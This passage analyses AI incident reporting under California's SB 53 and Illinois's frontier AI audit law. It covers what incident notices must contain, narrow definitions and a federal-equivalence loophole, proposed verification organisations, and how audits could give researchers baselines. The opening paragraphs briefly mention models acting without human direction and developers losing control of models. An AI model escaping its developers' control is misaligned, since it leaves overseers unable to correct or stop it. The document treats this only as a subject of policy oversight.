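California's report may be disappointing because the public will see only totals. Each incident notice has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the notices are exempt from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. CalMatters (2025) expected the report might show how far models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction.

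The report may also omit the year's best-known incidents, because the law's definition is narrow. The governor has asked for ways to include a range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A January report with few or no incidents would not show that 2026 was a safe year.

Later incident counts may not be comparable with the first. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They are not binding, and the legislature would have to approve them. If they are approved, reported incidents will rise even if models behave no worse. The state could keep the counts comparable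 by publishing totals under both the old and new definitions for a few years.

Another provision of SB 53 could make California's incident totals inconsistent over time. The emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report anything to the state. A company could then comply by following the federal rule, and its incidents might no longer appear in California's totals.

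Licensed verification organisations would provide the most valuable data under the November proposals. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that these organisations would have sufficient access to models and would give state regulators unredacted findings. Officials could then compare a company's disclosures with the organisations' findings. That comparison would be a better measure of how much officials learn from voluntary disclosure than any count of published reports.

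Illinois's audits should reveal more about companies' conduct than the state's incident totals will. The auditor must describe and explain any material departures from the act's framework rules and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the company must keep an unredacted copy of the audit for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The state will routinely receive only the redacted version. The auditor doesn't have to check directly whether a company reported every incident, because the act covers incident reports in a separate section.

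Illinois's framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, so the first audits will have no earlier ones for comparison. A company could provide a baseline by commissioning a trial audit in 2027. Without one, researchers could compare different subjects within the same company. By 2025, a company's voluntary framework already covered some of the act's ten subjects but not others. If voluntary frameworks build lasting ability, auditors should find fewer serious departures on the subjects already covered than on the new ones.

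Comparing subjects within a company removes differences that affect the whole company, such as how much its leaders care about safety. The subjects covered by earlier promises might be easier, so researchers should also look at companies for which the same subjects were new. If one company had promised to protect its model weights since 2023 and another had not, the first should do better on weight security than expected from its record on other subjects. With so few large developers, even a clear result would be only suggestive. Researchers could make it more convincing by publishing their predictions before the first audits appear.
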